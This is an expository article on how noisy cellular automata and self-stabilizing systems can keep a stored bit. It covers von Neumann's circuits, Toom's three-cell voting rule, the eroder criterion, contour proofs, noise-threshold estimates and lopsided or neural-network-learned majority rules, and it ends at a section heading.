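# Reliable computation in cellular automata and self-stabilizing distributed systems

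## Keeping one bit with unreliable parts that see only their neighbours

Probability theory and computer science both study how to compute reliably with unreliable parts. The parts are many and simple, each exchanges information only with its neighbours, each sometimes goes wrong, and there is no central controller. The problem is to determine whether such a system can keep a shared state, or recover one after a disturbance, and what size and time this requires. Probabilists have mostly studied this problem in cellular automata under random errors. Computer scientists have also studied self-stabilizing systems, which are networks of machines that return to correct operation from whatever state a fault has left them in.

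A cellular automaton is a lattice of identical cells, each in one of a few possible states. At each time step, every cell updates its state using the same fixed rule, the transition rule, which depends on its own state and those of its neighbours. Peter Gács (2023), in *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom*, traces the idea to John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam, who wanted to model biological systems in the 1940s.

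A small case shows how it works. Put ten cells in a ring, let each hold 0 or 1, and let each cell adopt the majority among its left neighbour, itself and its right neighbour. One step then looks like this:

now: 0 0 1 0 0 1 1 1 0 0

next: 0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0

The lone 1 becomes 0 because both its neighbours are 0. The block of three 1s stays at every further step, because even the cells at its ends have one neighbour that is also 1. Each row of ten digits is a configuration, and a finite patch of wrong cells in an otherwise uniform configuration is an island. This rule removes only islands of one cell.

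With noise, each cell departs from its rule at each update with some small probability ε, called the noise rate, independently of all the other cells. When it does, it takes the value opposite to the result of its vote. Many theorems need less than full independence. In *Reliable Computation with Cellular Automata*, Gács (1986) assumes only that, for any k combinations of cell and time, the probability of an error at all of them is at most εᵏ. Gács remarks in *Reliable Cellular Automata with Self-Organization* that an adversary may pick the errors within that limit. A result that holds under this condition is therefore stronger than one for independent errors.

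Physicists often measure the noise rate differently. In *Squeezing codes* (Lake and Ro, 2025), noise has probability p of replacing a cell's state with a random one, which may happen to be correct. If both values are equally likely, a p of 10% amounts to an ε of 5%. A second parameter measures bias, the tendency of noise to push cells towards one state more often than the other. Under complete bias, a cell that should be in the disfavoured state goes wrong with the full probability p.

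### The test

The cells of a noisy automaton all start at 0 or all start at 1. The automaton has kept this bit if an observer who sees the cells after it has run, and who knows the rule and the noise rate but not the start, can tell which start it was. Gács says that the automaton remembers its start if, at every later time, each cell is in its original state with probability above 2/3.

*Ergodicity of some classes of cellular automata subject to noise* (2017) points out that a system that cannot keep even one bit cannot compute either, since its output would be noise unrelated to its input.

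The difficulty comes from rare events on a large lattice. At a noise rate of 1%, the chance that ten given neighbouring cells all flip at the same step is 10⁻²⁰. On a big enough lattice this happens somewhere at every step, and so do larger clusters of errors. The automaton must remove these islands of wrong cells even though, as Lake and Ro stress, no cell has access to all the information it is helping to protect. A cell at the edge of an island has 0s on one side and 1s on the other, and nothing nearby marks which side is the island.

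### Why occasional comparison is not enough

The obvious remedy is to keep spare copies and compare them now and then. Consider first what happens to a single copy between comparisons. John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, worked this out for a memory element that errs with probability ε in each cycle. If ρₛ is the probability that it still holds the right value after s cycles, then

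ρₛ₊₁ = (1 − ε)ρₛ + ε(1 − ρₛ), and hence ρₛ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)ˢ (ρ₀ − ½).

The element's advantage over a coin toss shrinks by a constant factor each cycle. At ε = 0.01, its probability of being right stays above the two-thirds standard for 54 cycles and falls to about 50.1% after 300.

If the copies do not interact, the bit's lifetime grows only with the logarithm of their number. A majority vote over many independent copies can detect a small remaining advantage for the correct value, but that advantage shrinks exponentially with time, while the precision of the vote grows only as the square root of the number of copies. With the same ε, a vote over a hundred copies gives the right answer at least two times in three for about 155 cycles, and a vote over a million copies does so for about 380.

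So the copies have to be compared before they decay, which in a large machine means almost immediately. A computer with a million parts and a 1% noise rate suffers about ten thousand faults per step. Gács objects that if two such computers run side by side, both will almost certainly have gone wrong before the next check. If the two copies disagree, the comparison also doesn't show which is right. The comparing device is also unreliable, and von Neumann observed that an output can never be more reliable than the last element that produces it.

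If the interval between corrections is shortened to a single step and neighbouring cells do the comparing, correction becomes part of the transition rule. Every cell then constantly repairs its surroundings, using the same error-prone steps it uses for everything else.

### Why every finite automaton forgets

No rule, however clever, lets a finite noisy automaton keep its bit forever. Suppose it has n two-state cells, each of which flips independently with probability ε after applying the rule. From any configuration whatever, each of the 2ⁿ possible configurations has a chance of at least εⁿ of coming next. Now run two versions, one from all 0s and one from all 1s. It is possible to pair up their random choices so that at each step they have a chance of at least (2ε)ⁿ of landing in the same configuration, after which they stay together. The statistical difference between them after t steps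 is therefore at most

(1 − (2ε)ⁿ)ᵗ,

which goes to zero as t grows. For a single cell the formula reduces to von Neumann's.

A system is ergodic if it converges to the same statistical state from every start, so that it eventually retains no information about where it began. Every finite noisy automaton is ergodic. The bound still allows a very long memory. With ten cells and ε = 0.01, (2ε)ⁿ is about 10⁻¹⁷, so this argument alone does not exclude a memory that lasts about 10¹⁷ steps. Gács noted in 1986 that, in general, n cells can keep a bit for a time at most exponential in n. The interesting question is whether a given rule comes anywhere near that limit.

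Theorists therefore study infinite lattices. With infinitely many cells, the chance (2ε)ⁿ becomes zero, so the argument no longer applies and an automaton may or may not forget. Deciding which can be hard. The 2017 paper on ergodicity notes that proofs of forgetting are often missing at low noise, even where simulations and rough arguments leave little doubt.

The memory lifetime of a finite system is how long it keeps its stored bit with a stated probability, say 2/3. The speed at which influence travels links this lifetime to the behaviour of the infinite system. If each cell reads only its nearest neighbours, an event can affect cells at most one place further away per step, so a single cell on a ring of m cells behaves for roughly the first m/2 steps exactly as it would on an infinite line. If the infinite system has lost the bit by step 1,000, a single cell in any ring of more than about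 2,000 cells has lost it by then too, and adding cells does not extend the memory lifetime. Gács proves a general version of this.

The same reasoning gives a weaker result in the other direction. If the infinite system keeps its bit, the ring keeps it for at least about m/2 steps, but a longer lifetime needs a separate proof. Such a proof exists for Toom's rule, a two-dimensional voting rule. In the lecture slides *Reliably computing cellular automata*, Gács credits Piotr Berman and Janos Simon with showing that the rule's lifetime on an L × L lattice with joined edges exceeds 2ᶜᴸ for some c > 0 if the noise is low enough, so doubling L squares the guaranteed lifetime. In physics, Pajouheshgar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Landscape of Non-Equilibrium Memories with Neural Cellular Automata*, define a robust memory as a rule whose lifetime grows without limit as the lattice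 grows, over a whole range of noise strengths and biases.

Where no proof exists, researchers estimate memory lifetimes by simulation. *Renormalization for Robust Memory without Synchronization* (2026) simulates two-dimensional rules under noise biased as strongly as possible against the stored state. To avoid counting a brief swing as a loss, it averages all the cells over a sliding window of L²/2 sweeps, where a sweep is one update per cell on average. The lifetime ends at the start of the first window in which the average no longer favours the original state. The paper then fits the mean lifetimes against L, and a positive coefficient on the linear term indicates exponential growth.

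Such measurements can make a bad memory look good if the lattices are too small. *Brownian ratchets and pumps universally simulate many-body active dynamics* (2026), which builds a physical model of Toom's rule, describes how the lifetime changes with lattice size at settings where the memory is bad. It first grows exponentially, as it would in a good memory, and falls back to a plateau only beyond a critical size.

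### Von Neumann's circuits

Von Neumann solved a version of the problem for circuits well before anyone solved it for cellular automata. In lectures given in 1952 and published in 1956, he replaced each wire with a bundle of wires that all carry the same bit, and placed a restoring organ at intervals along the bundle. The organ splits each wire into three, shuffles the copies at random and takes majorities of three. If a fraction α of the incoming wires is wrong, about 3α² − 2α³ of the outgoing wires are wrong, not counting new errors, so one pass reduces 20% to 10.4% and a second reduces it to 3%. A circuit of N gates needs bundles of on the order of log N wires, so the reliable circuit has on the order of N log N gates. The constants are large. At a gate error rate of 0.5%, von Neumann estimated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of 14,000 wires to run for eight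 hours between errors.

The weak point is the wiring, which the proof assumes never fails. The random shuffle connects distant places in a pattern that is neither local nor uniform. Gács objected in 1986 that nobody could lay out such circuits in three-dimensional space with wires of constant length, and that a wire's probability of failing should approach 1 as the wire gets longer. A cellular automaton has only short connections, arranged the same way everywhere, so any larger organization among the cells has to exist in their states, where noise can damage it.

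### Which faults, and which guarantee

All of these results concern transient faults, which change a part's state but leave its rule intact. A cell that errs at one step applies the correct rule again at the next, though possibly to wrong inputs. Gács set permanent failure aside in 1986, while granting that it may matter more in practice. Permanent failure would violate the theorems' noise condition, which requires the probability that a given cell errs at each of a hundred given steps to be at most ε¹⁰⁰, because a broken cell can keep erring.

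A Byzantine fault is even worse, because the machine may then behave in any way, including sending different messages to different neighbours. An ordinary cellular automaton cannot model this last behaviour, since all of a cell's neighbours read the same state.

Even for transient faults, "reliable" can mean two things. Toom's rule and Gács's one-dimensional automaton preserve a state while faults keep occurring. If the noise rate is below some threshold and the system starts in a correct state, each cell is probably right at any given moment, although a large lattice always contains some wrong cells. Edsger Dijkstra's token ring, a 1974 design for a network of machines, is certain to return to correct operation once faults stop, even if any number of transient faults have put the machines in an arbitrary state. The guarantee does not cover how the ring behaves while faults continue.

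Neither guarantee implies the other. Gács mentions one-dimensional rules that clear away any finite set of islands, but only if no new errors occur in the meantime. Conversely, no rule can make a one-bit memory recover its bit from an arbitrary state. If an accident sets every cell of a lattice that stored 0 to 1, the lattice has exactly the same configuration as one that had stored 1 all along, and a good memory will preserve it. Dijkstra's ring avoids this problem because it only has to return to some correct state, not necessarily the one it was in before.

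Reliable computation and self-stabilization overlap in the harder constructions. A large burst of errors can destroy the organization that cells have built up in a region, and the surviving cells must rebuild it from arbitrary states while new faults keep occurring. Gács describes a large part of his problem as essentially one of self-stabilization.

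## Toom's rule in two dimensions

On a square lattice, the natural way to correct errors is for each cell to take the majority value among itself and its neighbours to the north, east, south and west. Majority voting fails on a line, as a later section explains, but this symmetric vote comes close to working on the plane. Correcting its one weakness leads to Toom's rule, named after the mathematician Andrei Toom, which does work and uses a vote among only three cells.

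### Why the symmetric vote falls short

Suppose the lattice stores 0, so wrong cells hold 1. Without noise, the symmetric vote does not shrink a square island of wrong cells. A corner cell of the square has two wrong neighbours, so three of its five votes are for 1, counting its own, and every other cell of the square has more. *Peierls bounds from Toom contours* (Swart, Szabó and Toninelli, 2026) gives the smallest case, a 2 × 2 block of wrong cells that stays forever.

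Noise wears an island down because errors at corners last. If a cell at an outer corner flips to 0 by mistake, two of its neighbours hold 0 and two hold 1, so its own 0 breaks the tie in the next vote and the gap remains. At an inner corner, a correct cell has two wrong neighbours, so an error that flips it to 1 also lasts. With unbiased noise, each outer corner loses cells as fast as each inner corner gains them. But the outline of an island without holes has four more outer corners than inner ones, so at low noise the island loses a net of roughly 4ε cells per step, whatever its size.

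A constant loss of area means that a large island shrinks slowly. If its area πR² falls by k cells per step, then

dR/dt = −a/R, with a = k/2π,

and the island disappears after about R²/2a steps. Gács cites simulations and informal arguments that agree with this, with a square of side n taking on the order of n² steps.

Now suppose that the noise turns 0s into 1s more often than 1s into 0s. Inner corners then fill up faster than outer corners wear away. Along a slanting stretch of boundary the two kinds alternate, so the number of places where the island can gain a cell grows with its perimeter, and the boundary advances at some speed v that does not depend on R. Putting the two effects together gives

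dR/dt = v − a/R.

They balance at the critical radius R_c = a/v. Smaller islands shrink and larger ones grow without limit. With a = 0.05 and v = 0.001, for example, the critical radius is 50 cells. A weaker bias makes v smaller and R_c larger, but R_c stays finite for any nonzero bias.

If the critical radius is finite, a large lattice eventually loses its memory, because noise will at some point make a whole patch of that size wrong somewhere, and this tends to happen sooner on a larger lattice. Beyond some size, adding cells therefore no longer lengthens the memory lifetime. Complete bias is worse, since the noise never repairs a wrong cell and four neighbouring errors are enough to start an island that only grows. Pajouheshgar and colleagues point to the same defect in the usual dynamics of the Ising model, the textbook model of a magnet, where a patch of width R also takes on the order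 of R² steps to vanish. They argue that a robust memory has to remove a patch in a time proportional to its width.

If the noise is exactly unbiased, v is zero and islands of any size can shrink, so one would expect the symmetric vote to keep its bit. Simulations suggest that it does, but there is no proof. Swart and colleagues still listed the question as a long-standing open problem in April 2026, and they conjecture that the vote loses its bit under every other mixture of errors.

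Proofs do exist for some closely related rules in which the noise depends on how clear the vote was. Gács describes one in which only a cell's four neighbours vote. The odds of the cell taking the minority value are ε² to 1 if the vote splits three to one, and the odds of it going against a unanimous vote are ε⁴ to 1. A fair coin toss settles a tie. This process is equivalent to an Ising model, which is known to have two stable states at low temperature. Gács calls it very delicate, because the slightest preference for one value makes it lose its memory.

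### A vote among three cells

In Toom's rule, each cell takes the majority of itself, its northern neighbour and its eastern neighbour, ignoring the southern and western ones. Swart and colleagues trace the rule to computer simulations that Vasilyev, Petrovskaya and Pyatetski-Shapiro published in 1969. Toom heard about the simulations at a seminar, and in 1974 he published a proof whose method covers the rule.

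We can see what changes by looking at a 3 × 3 island of wrong cells. Its south-western cell is at (0, 0), with x increasing to the east and y to the north. Without noise, no cell outside the square ever becomes wrong, and the rows of the island develop as follows.

| Step | Row y = 2 | Row y = 1 | Row y = 0 | Wrong cells | Largest x + y among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 | 9 | 4 |
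| 1 | 1 1 0 | 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 | 8 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 0 0 | 1 1 0 | 1 1 1 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 | 1 1 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 1 0 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 | – |

The island disappears in five steps, and the last column shows why. Let m be the largest value of x + y among the wrong cells. The northern and eastern neighbours of a wrong cell with x + y = m lie on the next diagonal, where every cell is correct, so they outvote it. Every cell beyond diagonal m is correct and has correct northern and eastern neighbours, so it stays correct. Therefore m falls by at least one at every step.

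The island also cannot spread west or south. A cell just west of its westernmost column has at most one wrong input, the eastern one, and a cell just south of its southernmost row has at most the northern one wrong. If a is the smallest x and b the smallest y among the wrong cells, the island stays inside the triangle with x ≥ a, y ≥ b and x + y ≤ m, and the long side of that triangle moves inwards by one diagonal per step. An island of any shape therefore disappears after at most m − a − b + 1 steps.

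Under Toom's rule, a square of side n lasts 2n − 1 steps, so a square of side 100 lasts 199 steps. Under the symmetric vote with unbiased noise of ε = 1%, the same square loses roughly 4ε cells per step and lasts about 250,000 steps.

The difference comes from the shape of the neighbourhood. If a straight boundary with 1s to its west and 0s to its east moved east under the symmetric vote, rotating the picture by 180 degrees would give a boundary with 1s to its east that moved west, because the rotation leaves the five-cell neighbourhood unchanged. Exchanging 0s and 1s, which a majority vote treats alike, would then put the 1s back in the west, with the boundary still moving west. The same boundary cannot move both ways, so it must stay still. Pajouheshgar and colleagues use this argument for every majority vote whose neighbourhood looks the same after a half-turn. Under such a vote, only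 curvature can move a boundary, and a large island has little curvature.

Toom's neighbourhood is not symmetric under a half-turn, so the argument does not apply. Horizontal and vertical boundaries still do not move, but a diagonal boundary running from north-west to south-east moves one diagonal to the south-west at every step, no matter which side is wrong. An island therefore retreats on its north-eastern side, while its south-western side advances only until it has filled the corner between the island's westernmost column and southernmost row, neither of which it can cross. The straight boundaries stop this advance regardless of the island's size.

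Low noise slows this erosion without stopping it. Errors may push the boundary outwards at some speed v, but the inward speed is now fixed, whereas under the symmetric vote it is a/R. If the noise is low enough, v is less than the inward speed and islands of any size shrink. Gács shows a simulated island that still shrinks when every error favours the wrong state and the noise rate is 4%. *Generic two-phase coexistence in nonequilibrium systems* maps the rule's behaviour for different amounts of noise and bias, and finds a broad region in which islands of either value are unstable even when the noise favours that value. The rule tolerates stronger bias when the noise is lower. In the Ising model, by contrast, the two states can coexist only at zero bias.

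The rule also needs a preferred direction. Suppose that at each update a cell picks at random which two neighbours to consult: north and east, north and west, south and west, or south and east, each with probability 1/4. Each of these four votes erases every island if all cells always use it. Swart and colleagues nevertheless expect the random mixture to lose its memory, because boundaries would no longer move in any direction on average. They conjecture that the memory returns if cells choose one pair even slightly more often than the opposite pair.

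### Which rules erase every island

An eroder is a rule that, without noise, removes every island in finite time. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary rule is an eroder, even on a line. But Toom found a simple test for monotone rules, where changing an input from 0 to 1 never changes the output from 1 to 0. All majority votes are monotone.

The test uses null sets, where a set of a cell's inputs is null if the output is 0 whenever all of those inputs are 0. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex region that contains them, such as a segment for two points or a triangle for three points not on one line. Toom proved that a monotone rule erases every island of 1s if and only if the convex hulls of its null sets have no point in common. Checking the minimal null sets is enough. These are the null sets that stop being null if any input is removed.

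Toom's rule has three inputs, the cell itself at (0, 0), the northern neighbour at (0, 1) and the eastern neighbour at (1, 0). Any two of them decide the vote, so the minimal null sets are

{(0, 0), (0, 1)}, {(0, 0), (1, 0)} and {(0, 1), (1, 0)}.

The convex hulls of the three pairs are the sides of a triangle. Any two sides meet only at a corner, and the third side does not contain that corner, so no point lies on all three sides and the rule is an eroder. (The list in Gács's memoir misprints the third pair.)

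For the symmetric vote, any three of the five inputs form a minimal null set. Such a triple contains either the central cell or two opposite neighbours with the central cell halfway between them, so its hull always contains the point (0, 0). The hulls therefore have a common point and the rule fails the test, as the permanent 2 × 2 block already showed.

Convex hulls matter for erosion because they limit how the boundary of an island can move. Suppose that some point v lies in the hulls of all null sets, and that the 1s fill one side of a straight line and the 0s fill the other. A cell at position z can become 0 only if one of its null sets lies entirely among the 0s. Because a half-plane is convex, the hull of that null set, which contains z + v, then also lies on the side of the 0s. Every cell z for which z + v lies on the side of the 1s will therefore hold 1 at the next step, so the 1s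 will cover at least their original region shifted by −v. The same shift works for boundaries in all directions, so a large island can drift but its sides do not close in on each other.

Gács gives an example where the common point lies between the cells. A cell becomes 1 if at least one of (0, 0) and (1, 1) holds 1 and at least one of (0, 1) and (1, 0) does too. The minimal null sets are these two pairs, and their hulls are the diagonals of a unit square, which cross at (½, ½). The test counts all points of the plane, not only cells, so the rule is not an eroder. For example, a 2 × 2 block of 1s turns into a plus-shaped island of five cells, and one step later it is a 2 × 2 block again, one cell west and one cell south of the original. This cycle repeats, so the island never disappears.

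If the hulls have no common point, straight boundaries in a few suitable directions close in on the errors, and in the plane three directions are always enough. Swart and colleagues give a second test based on this, in which one chooses directions that sum to zero and checks whether the speeds at which the correct state advances from them have a positive sum. For Toom's rule, the west and south boundaries have speed 0 and the diagonal one has speed 1, so the triangle shrinks.

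A memory must protect both of its values, so the rule must erase islands of 0s among 1s as well as islands of 1s among 0s. Majority votes among an odd number of cells treat both values alike, so checking one kind of island is enough. Other rules may protect only one value. For example, under one such rule a cell becomes 0 if it already holds 0 or if its northern and eastern neighbours both do. This rule can protect a stored 0 because it erases every island of 1s, but it cannot protect a stored 1 because a single 0 among 1s stays forever.

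### The stability theorem

Erosion describes what happens without noise. In 1980 Toom proved that, for monotone rules with two states, it also settles what happens with noise. Call a cell at a particular time a space-time point, and call the point faulty if the cell departs from its rule there. Let every cell start at 0, and suppose that for every finite set S of space-time points,

P(all points of S are faulty) ≤ ε^|S|,

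where |S| is the number of points in S. If the rule is an eroder, the probability that a given cell is wrong at a given time is below some h(ε), which is the same for all cells and all times and goes to zero as ε does. If the rule is not an eroder, the state does not survive even the weakest noise that pushes cells only towards 1.

Gács's 1986 condition on errors is the same. It doesn't restrict the direction of errors, so it allows any bias, including noise that always produces the wrong value. It also allows some dependence between faults. Suppose that each fault strikes a cell and its eastern neighbour together, with probability δ for each such pair at each step, independently of other strikes. For k given points to be faulty, at least k/2 pairs must have been struck, and each point belongs to two pairs. The probability is therefore at most 2ᵏδ^(k/2), and the condition holds with ε = 2√δ.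 If δ is one in a million, ε is 0.002, about a thousand times the true rate of faults per cell.

ε rises quickly with the size of the groups. If faults strike rows of ten cells together, the same calculation gives ε = 10δ^(1/10), so even δ = 10⁻¹⁰ gives ε = 1, and the condition then excludes nothing. On an infinite lattice, a common cause that hits every cell at once breaks the condition no matter how rare it is, because ε^|S| approaches zero as S grows while the probability of the common cause stays fixed.

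For Toom's rule the theorem applies twice, to a lattice of 0s and to a lattice of 1s. If ε is small enough that h(ε) < 1/3, each cell has its original value with probability above 2/3 at any given time, so the rule passes the test for keeping a bit and the system is non-ergodic. *Phase transitions in probabilistic cellular automata* (2013) attributes the non-ergodicity to erosion combined with the symmetry between 0 and 1, and stresses that it holds for every degree of bias.

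The theorem is about infinite lattices. On an L × L lattice with opposite edges joined, the bound of Berman and Simon guarantees a lifetime that grows exponentially with L. The lifetime cannot grow much faster, because one full row and one full column of wrong cells are enough to destroy the bit. Each cell in the row has a wrong neighbour to the east, and each cell in the column has one to the north, so they all stay wrong. The correct cell just south of the row and just west of the column has two wrong inputs and turns wrong. The wrong value then spreads over the whole lattice in about 2L steps.

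This takes only 2L − 1 simultaneous faults among the L² cells, so the lifetime is at most on the order of (1/ε)^(2L). Pajouheshgar and colleagues note that two such loops of wrong cells also defeat the main rules in their study. The lifetime of a finite automaton is at most exponential in its number of cells n, and under Toom's rule it is exponential in √n.

### Tracing an error back to its causes

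The hard part of the theorem is showing that an eroder withstands noise. Toom's proof is a contour argument, also called a Peierls argument. Swart and colleagues describe his 1980 paper as quite hard to read, and several authors have since simplified or replaced the proof. For Toom's rule, the argument goes roughly as follows.

The first step is to find the faults responsible for an error. Hartarsky and Szabó (2022), in *Subcritical bootstrap percolation via Toom contours*, remark that because the rule is monotone, one only has to consider faults that produce the wrong value. Suppose that the cell at (x, y) is wrong at time t. Either there was a fault at that point, or the vote came out wrong. If the vote came out wrong, each of the three null sets must have contained a wrong cell at time t − 1, since a null set of correct cells would have forced a correct result. Three walkers start at (x,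 y) and go back in time, each moving from wrong cell to wrong cell. At each step, walker A moves to a wrong cell among the current cell and its north neighbor, walker B among the current cell and its east neighbor, and walker C among the north and east neighbors. A walker stops when it reaches a fault, which it must do because all cells were correct at the start.

Step two joins these paths into a single connected structure, the contour. After T steps back, A is still in column x, B is in row y, and C is on the diagonal where the coordinates add up to x + y + T. No cell lies on all three lines, so the walkers have separated and a single fault cannot account for all of them. They spread apart going back in time for the same reason that the triangle shrinks going forward. A larger error history takes more faults to sustain.

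The proof connects the paths by starting more groups of three walkers from suitable wrong cells between them, so that one walker of each kind arrives at every fault in the contour. The number of starting points then equals the number of faults, k. Each step by a C walker adds one unit of separation, and steps by A and B walkers add none. The separations must cancel over the whole contour because the walkers start and arrive in groups of three. Only the first steps of the additional groups can offset the separation added by C walkers, and each offsets a bounded amount. A contour with k faults therefore has at most some constant times k steps.

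Step three counts the contours. At each step there are only a few ways to continue, so at most cᵏ different contours with k faults can lead to a given cell, for some constant c. By the noise condition, each of them has all of its k faults with probability at most εᵏ. Adding up all the possibilities gives

P(the cell is wrong) ≤ Σ (cε)ᵏ = cε / (1 − cε), summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

The bound is valid if cε is below 1, and it goes to zero as ε does. It is below 1/3 when cε is below 1/4.

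The sum counts every contour separately, although many contours describe the same few faults. This makes c large and the guaranteed noise threshold small. Other proofs avoid contours. Bramson and Gray's 1991 proof, for example, compares the automaton with shapes that move in continuous space, then works up through increasingly large blocks of cells.

### How much noise the rule tolerates

The rigorous bounds on the threshold are for maximally biased noise, where each cell takes the wrong value with probability p regardless of the vote and otherwise follows the vote. The flip rate ε of correct cells is therefore p, compared with p/2 under unbiased random replacement. The threshold is the value of p up to which some correct cells survive forever on an infinite lattice that starts entirely correct.

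Swart and colleagues carefully analyzed Toom's own method and obtained a lower bound of 3⁻²¹ on the error threshold, about one error in ten billion updates. Hartarsky and Szabó raised this to 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ in 2022. Swart, Szabó and Toninelli obtained the best of these bounds, 1/12,000, in *Peierls bounds from random Toom contours* (2025) by generating contours with a random process, which let them estimate the sum more tightly. They estimate from simulations that the true threshold is about 0.053, more than 600 times their bound.

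| Threshold | Kind of noise | Flip rate ε of correct cells | Replacement rate p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved lower bound, Swart and colleagues | one-sided | 9.6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 9.6 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Proved lower bound, Hartarsky and Szabó | one-sided | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Proved lower bound, Swart and colleagues | one-sided | 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Simulation, Swart and colleagues | one-sided | 0.053 | 0.053 |
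| Simulation, Makowiec, in *Critical properties of Toom cellular automata* | unbiased | 0.089 | 0.178 |
| Figure cited by Pajouheshgar and colleagues | unbiased, no common clock | about 0.07 | about 0.14 |

The gap between proof and simulation seems to come more from the method of proof than from the rule. For the rule that protects only a stored 0, a simpler kind of contour with two sorts of walkers is enough, and Swart and colleagues prove a threshold of at least 1/64. Simulations suggest 0.105, which is less than seven times as large. Much less is known about upper bounds for Toom's rule. Hartarsky and Szabó prove an upper bound of 0.3118 on the one-sided threshold and sketch an argument that lowers it to 0.2452.

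The simplest way to estimate the threshold by simulation is to start with all cells correct, run the automaton for a long time and see whether most cells remain correct. Swart and colleagues warn that this tends to overestimate the threshold, because just above it the correct state can persist for a very long time before it collapses. They instead measured how fast boundaries between the two states move at different noise levels. Gács mentions a slightly higher simulated threshold of 0.06, without specifying the bias.

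Toom's rule tolerates more noise when the noise is unbiased. Makowiec simulated this case on lattices of up to 200 × 200 cells and found the transition at a parameter value of 0.822 ± 0.002, where 1 means a noiseless vote and 0 means a coin toss. At the transition, a cell goes against its vote with probability (1 − 0.822)/2 ≈ 0.089, or about once in eleven updates.

How the memory fails also seems to depend on the bias. In Makowiec's simulations, the majority for the stored value shrinks continuously to zero as the noise approaches the threshold. Under one-sided noise, simulations by Swart and colleagues suggest a sudden drop, with a clear majority of correct cells right up to the threshold and none beyond it, but nobody had proved this by April 2026.

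Pajouheshgar and colleagues cite a figure of 14% for unbiased random replacement, which corresponds to a flip rate of about 7%. They use it as a comparison for a rule they simulated with asynchronous updating, in which each cell changes at its own random times. Toom's 1980 theorem does not cover asynchronous updating.

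## Other two-dimensional memories and updating without a common clock

For decades Toom's rule was the only two-dimensional memory that researchers had studied in any detail. Work from 2025 and 2026 has added many more, and has made progress towards removing the assumption in Toom's theorem that all cells update at the same moment.

### Lopsided votes

The symmetric vote fails because its voting region looks the same after a half-turn, so straight boundaries cannot move under it. Pajouheshgar and colleagues consider rules in which each cell adopts the majority state of an odd number of voters from the 3 × 3 block centred on it. They prove that with synchronous updating, where all cells change at once, such a rule is a robust memory if and only if no half-turn about a cell maps the set of voters onto itself.

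In their example, rule A, each cell takes the majority value of its northern, eastern, southern, western and north-eastern neighbours. The symmetric vote uses the cell itself instead of the north-eastern neighbour. The triangle that traps an island under Toom's rule also traps it under rule A. A cell just west of the island's westernmost column stays correct because its northern, southern and western neighbours are correct and make a majority of the five. A cell just south of the southernmost row stays correct for the same reason. Each cell on the outermost north-eastern diagonal has correct northern, north-eastern and eastern neighbours, so the island loses at least one diagonal per step.

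For an arbitrary set of voters, the proof looks at straight boundaries with slopes 2, −2, ½ and −½. A 3 × 3 block is too small to contain more than one step of such a boundary, and the step divides the eight outer cells into two groups of four. Suppose that the cell itself votes. The boundary then stays still only if both groups contain equally many voters. Let l and r be the numbers of voters in the left and right columns, and let n and s be 1 or 0 depending on whether the northern and southern neighbours vote. The two steep boundaries stay still only if

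l + n = r + s and l + s = r + n.

Subtracting one from the other gives n = s. The shallow boundaries give the same result for east and west, and combining all four equations does so for opposite corners. If no boundary moves, every voter therefore has another voter opposite it, and the set is symmetric. (If the cell itself does not vote, an odd number of voters cannot split evenly, and the boundaries move unless all the voters lie in one row or column, which is a symmetric case.)

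A single moving boundary is enough to erode any island of errors. The island fits inside two diamonds, one with shallow sides and one with steep sides. Because the rule is monotone, the errors stay inside both diamonds as the diamonds move. The diamonds keep their size but move at different velocities, so they eventually stop overlapping, and by then the errors are gone.

The theorem doesn't extend to larger voting regions. Pajouheshgar and colleagues give a counterexample in a 5 × 5 block, where the voters are the cell itself and the cells at (1, −1), (−1, −1), (2, 2) and (−2, 2). No half-turn preserves this set, but the vote doesn't erase large squares.

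### Rules found by training a neural network

There are 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴, two-state rules that read a 3 × 3 block, and almost none of them are memories. To find memories that are not majority votes, Pajouheshgar and colleagues trained a small neural network as the transition rule. They placed large patches of errors on a 64 × 64 lattice, ran the network for one to eight synchronous steps under noise of random bias, and adjusted its weights to bring the result closer to the correct state. They then recorded the trained network's output for each of the 512 possible blocks, which gave an ordinary two-state rule.

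Of 1,000 training runs, 37 produced rules that appeared in simulation to be robust memories. None of the 37 was a majority vote. All 387 rules that treated 0 and 1 alike failed. Most of the failures behaved much like a vote with half-turn symmetry. Only six of the 1,000 rules were not monotone, and all six were memories.

The table gives approximate noise thresholds for rule A and two of the learned rules. Each threshold is the percentage of updates in which noise replaces the cell's state, so for unbiased noise the flip rate ε is half the figure shown.

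| Rule | Updating | Noise always gives 1 | Unbiased noise | Noise always gives 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (majority of five) | synchronous | 5 | 32 | 5 |
| A | asynchronous | 4 | 26 | 4 |
| B (learned) | synchronous | 6 | 32 | 5 |
| B | asynchronous | 4 | 22 | 3 |
| C (learned) | synchronous | 9 | 34 | 11 |
| C | asynchronous | 8 | 26 | 10 |

All three tolerate far more unbiased noise than the 14% cited for Toom's rule. However, these figures come from a fairly short test, which measures whether the majority has flipped after a time of 5L on an L × L lattice and whether such flips become rarer as L grows.

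The rules also tolerate errors in their tables. For A, B and C, it takes more than about 50 random flips among the 512 entries before half of the altered rules can no longer shrink large islands of both kinds.

One of the learned rules, D, works as a memory only when there is some noise. Without noise, small islands of 0s among 1s stay forever, so D is not an eroder. Under unbiased noise, these islands accumulate and merge until 0s dominate, whatever the initial state. If the noise moderately favours 1, the noise and the rule together break up the islands, and the lattice can hold either value. Stronger noise destroys the memory. Toom's theorem that a monotone rule cannot withstand noise unless it is an eroder does not apply here, because D is not monotone. The evidence for D comes only from simulations.

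### Squeezing an island from two sides

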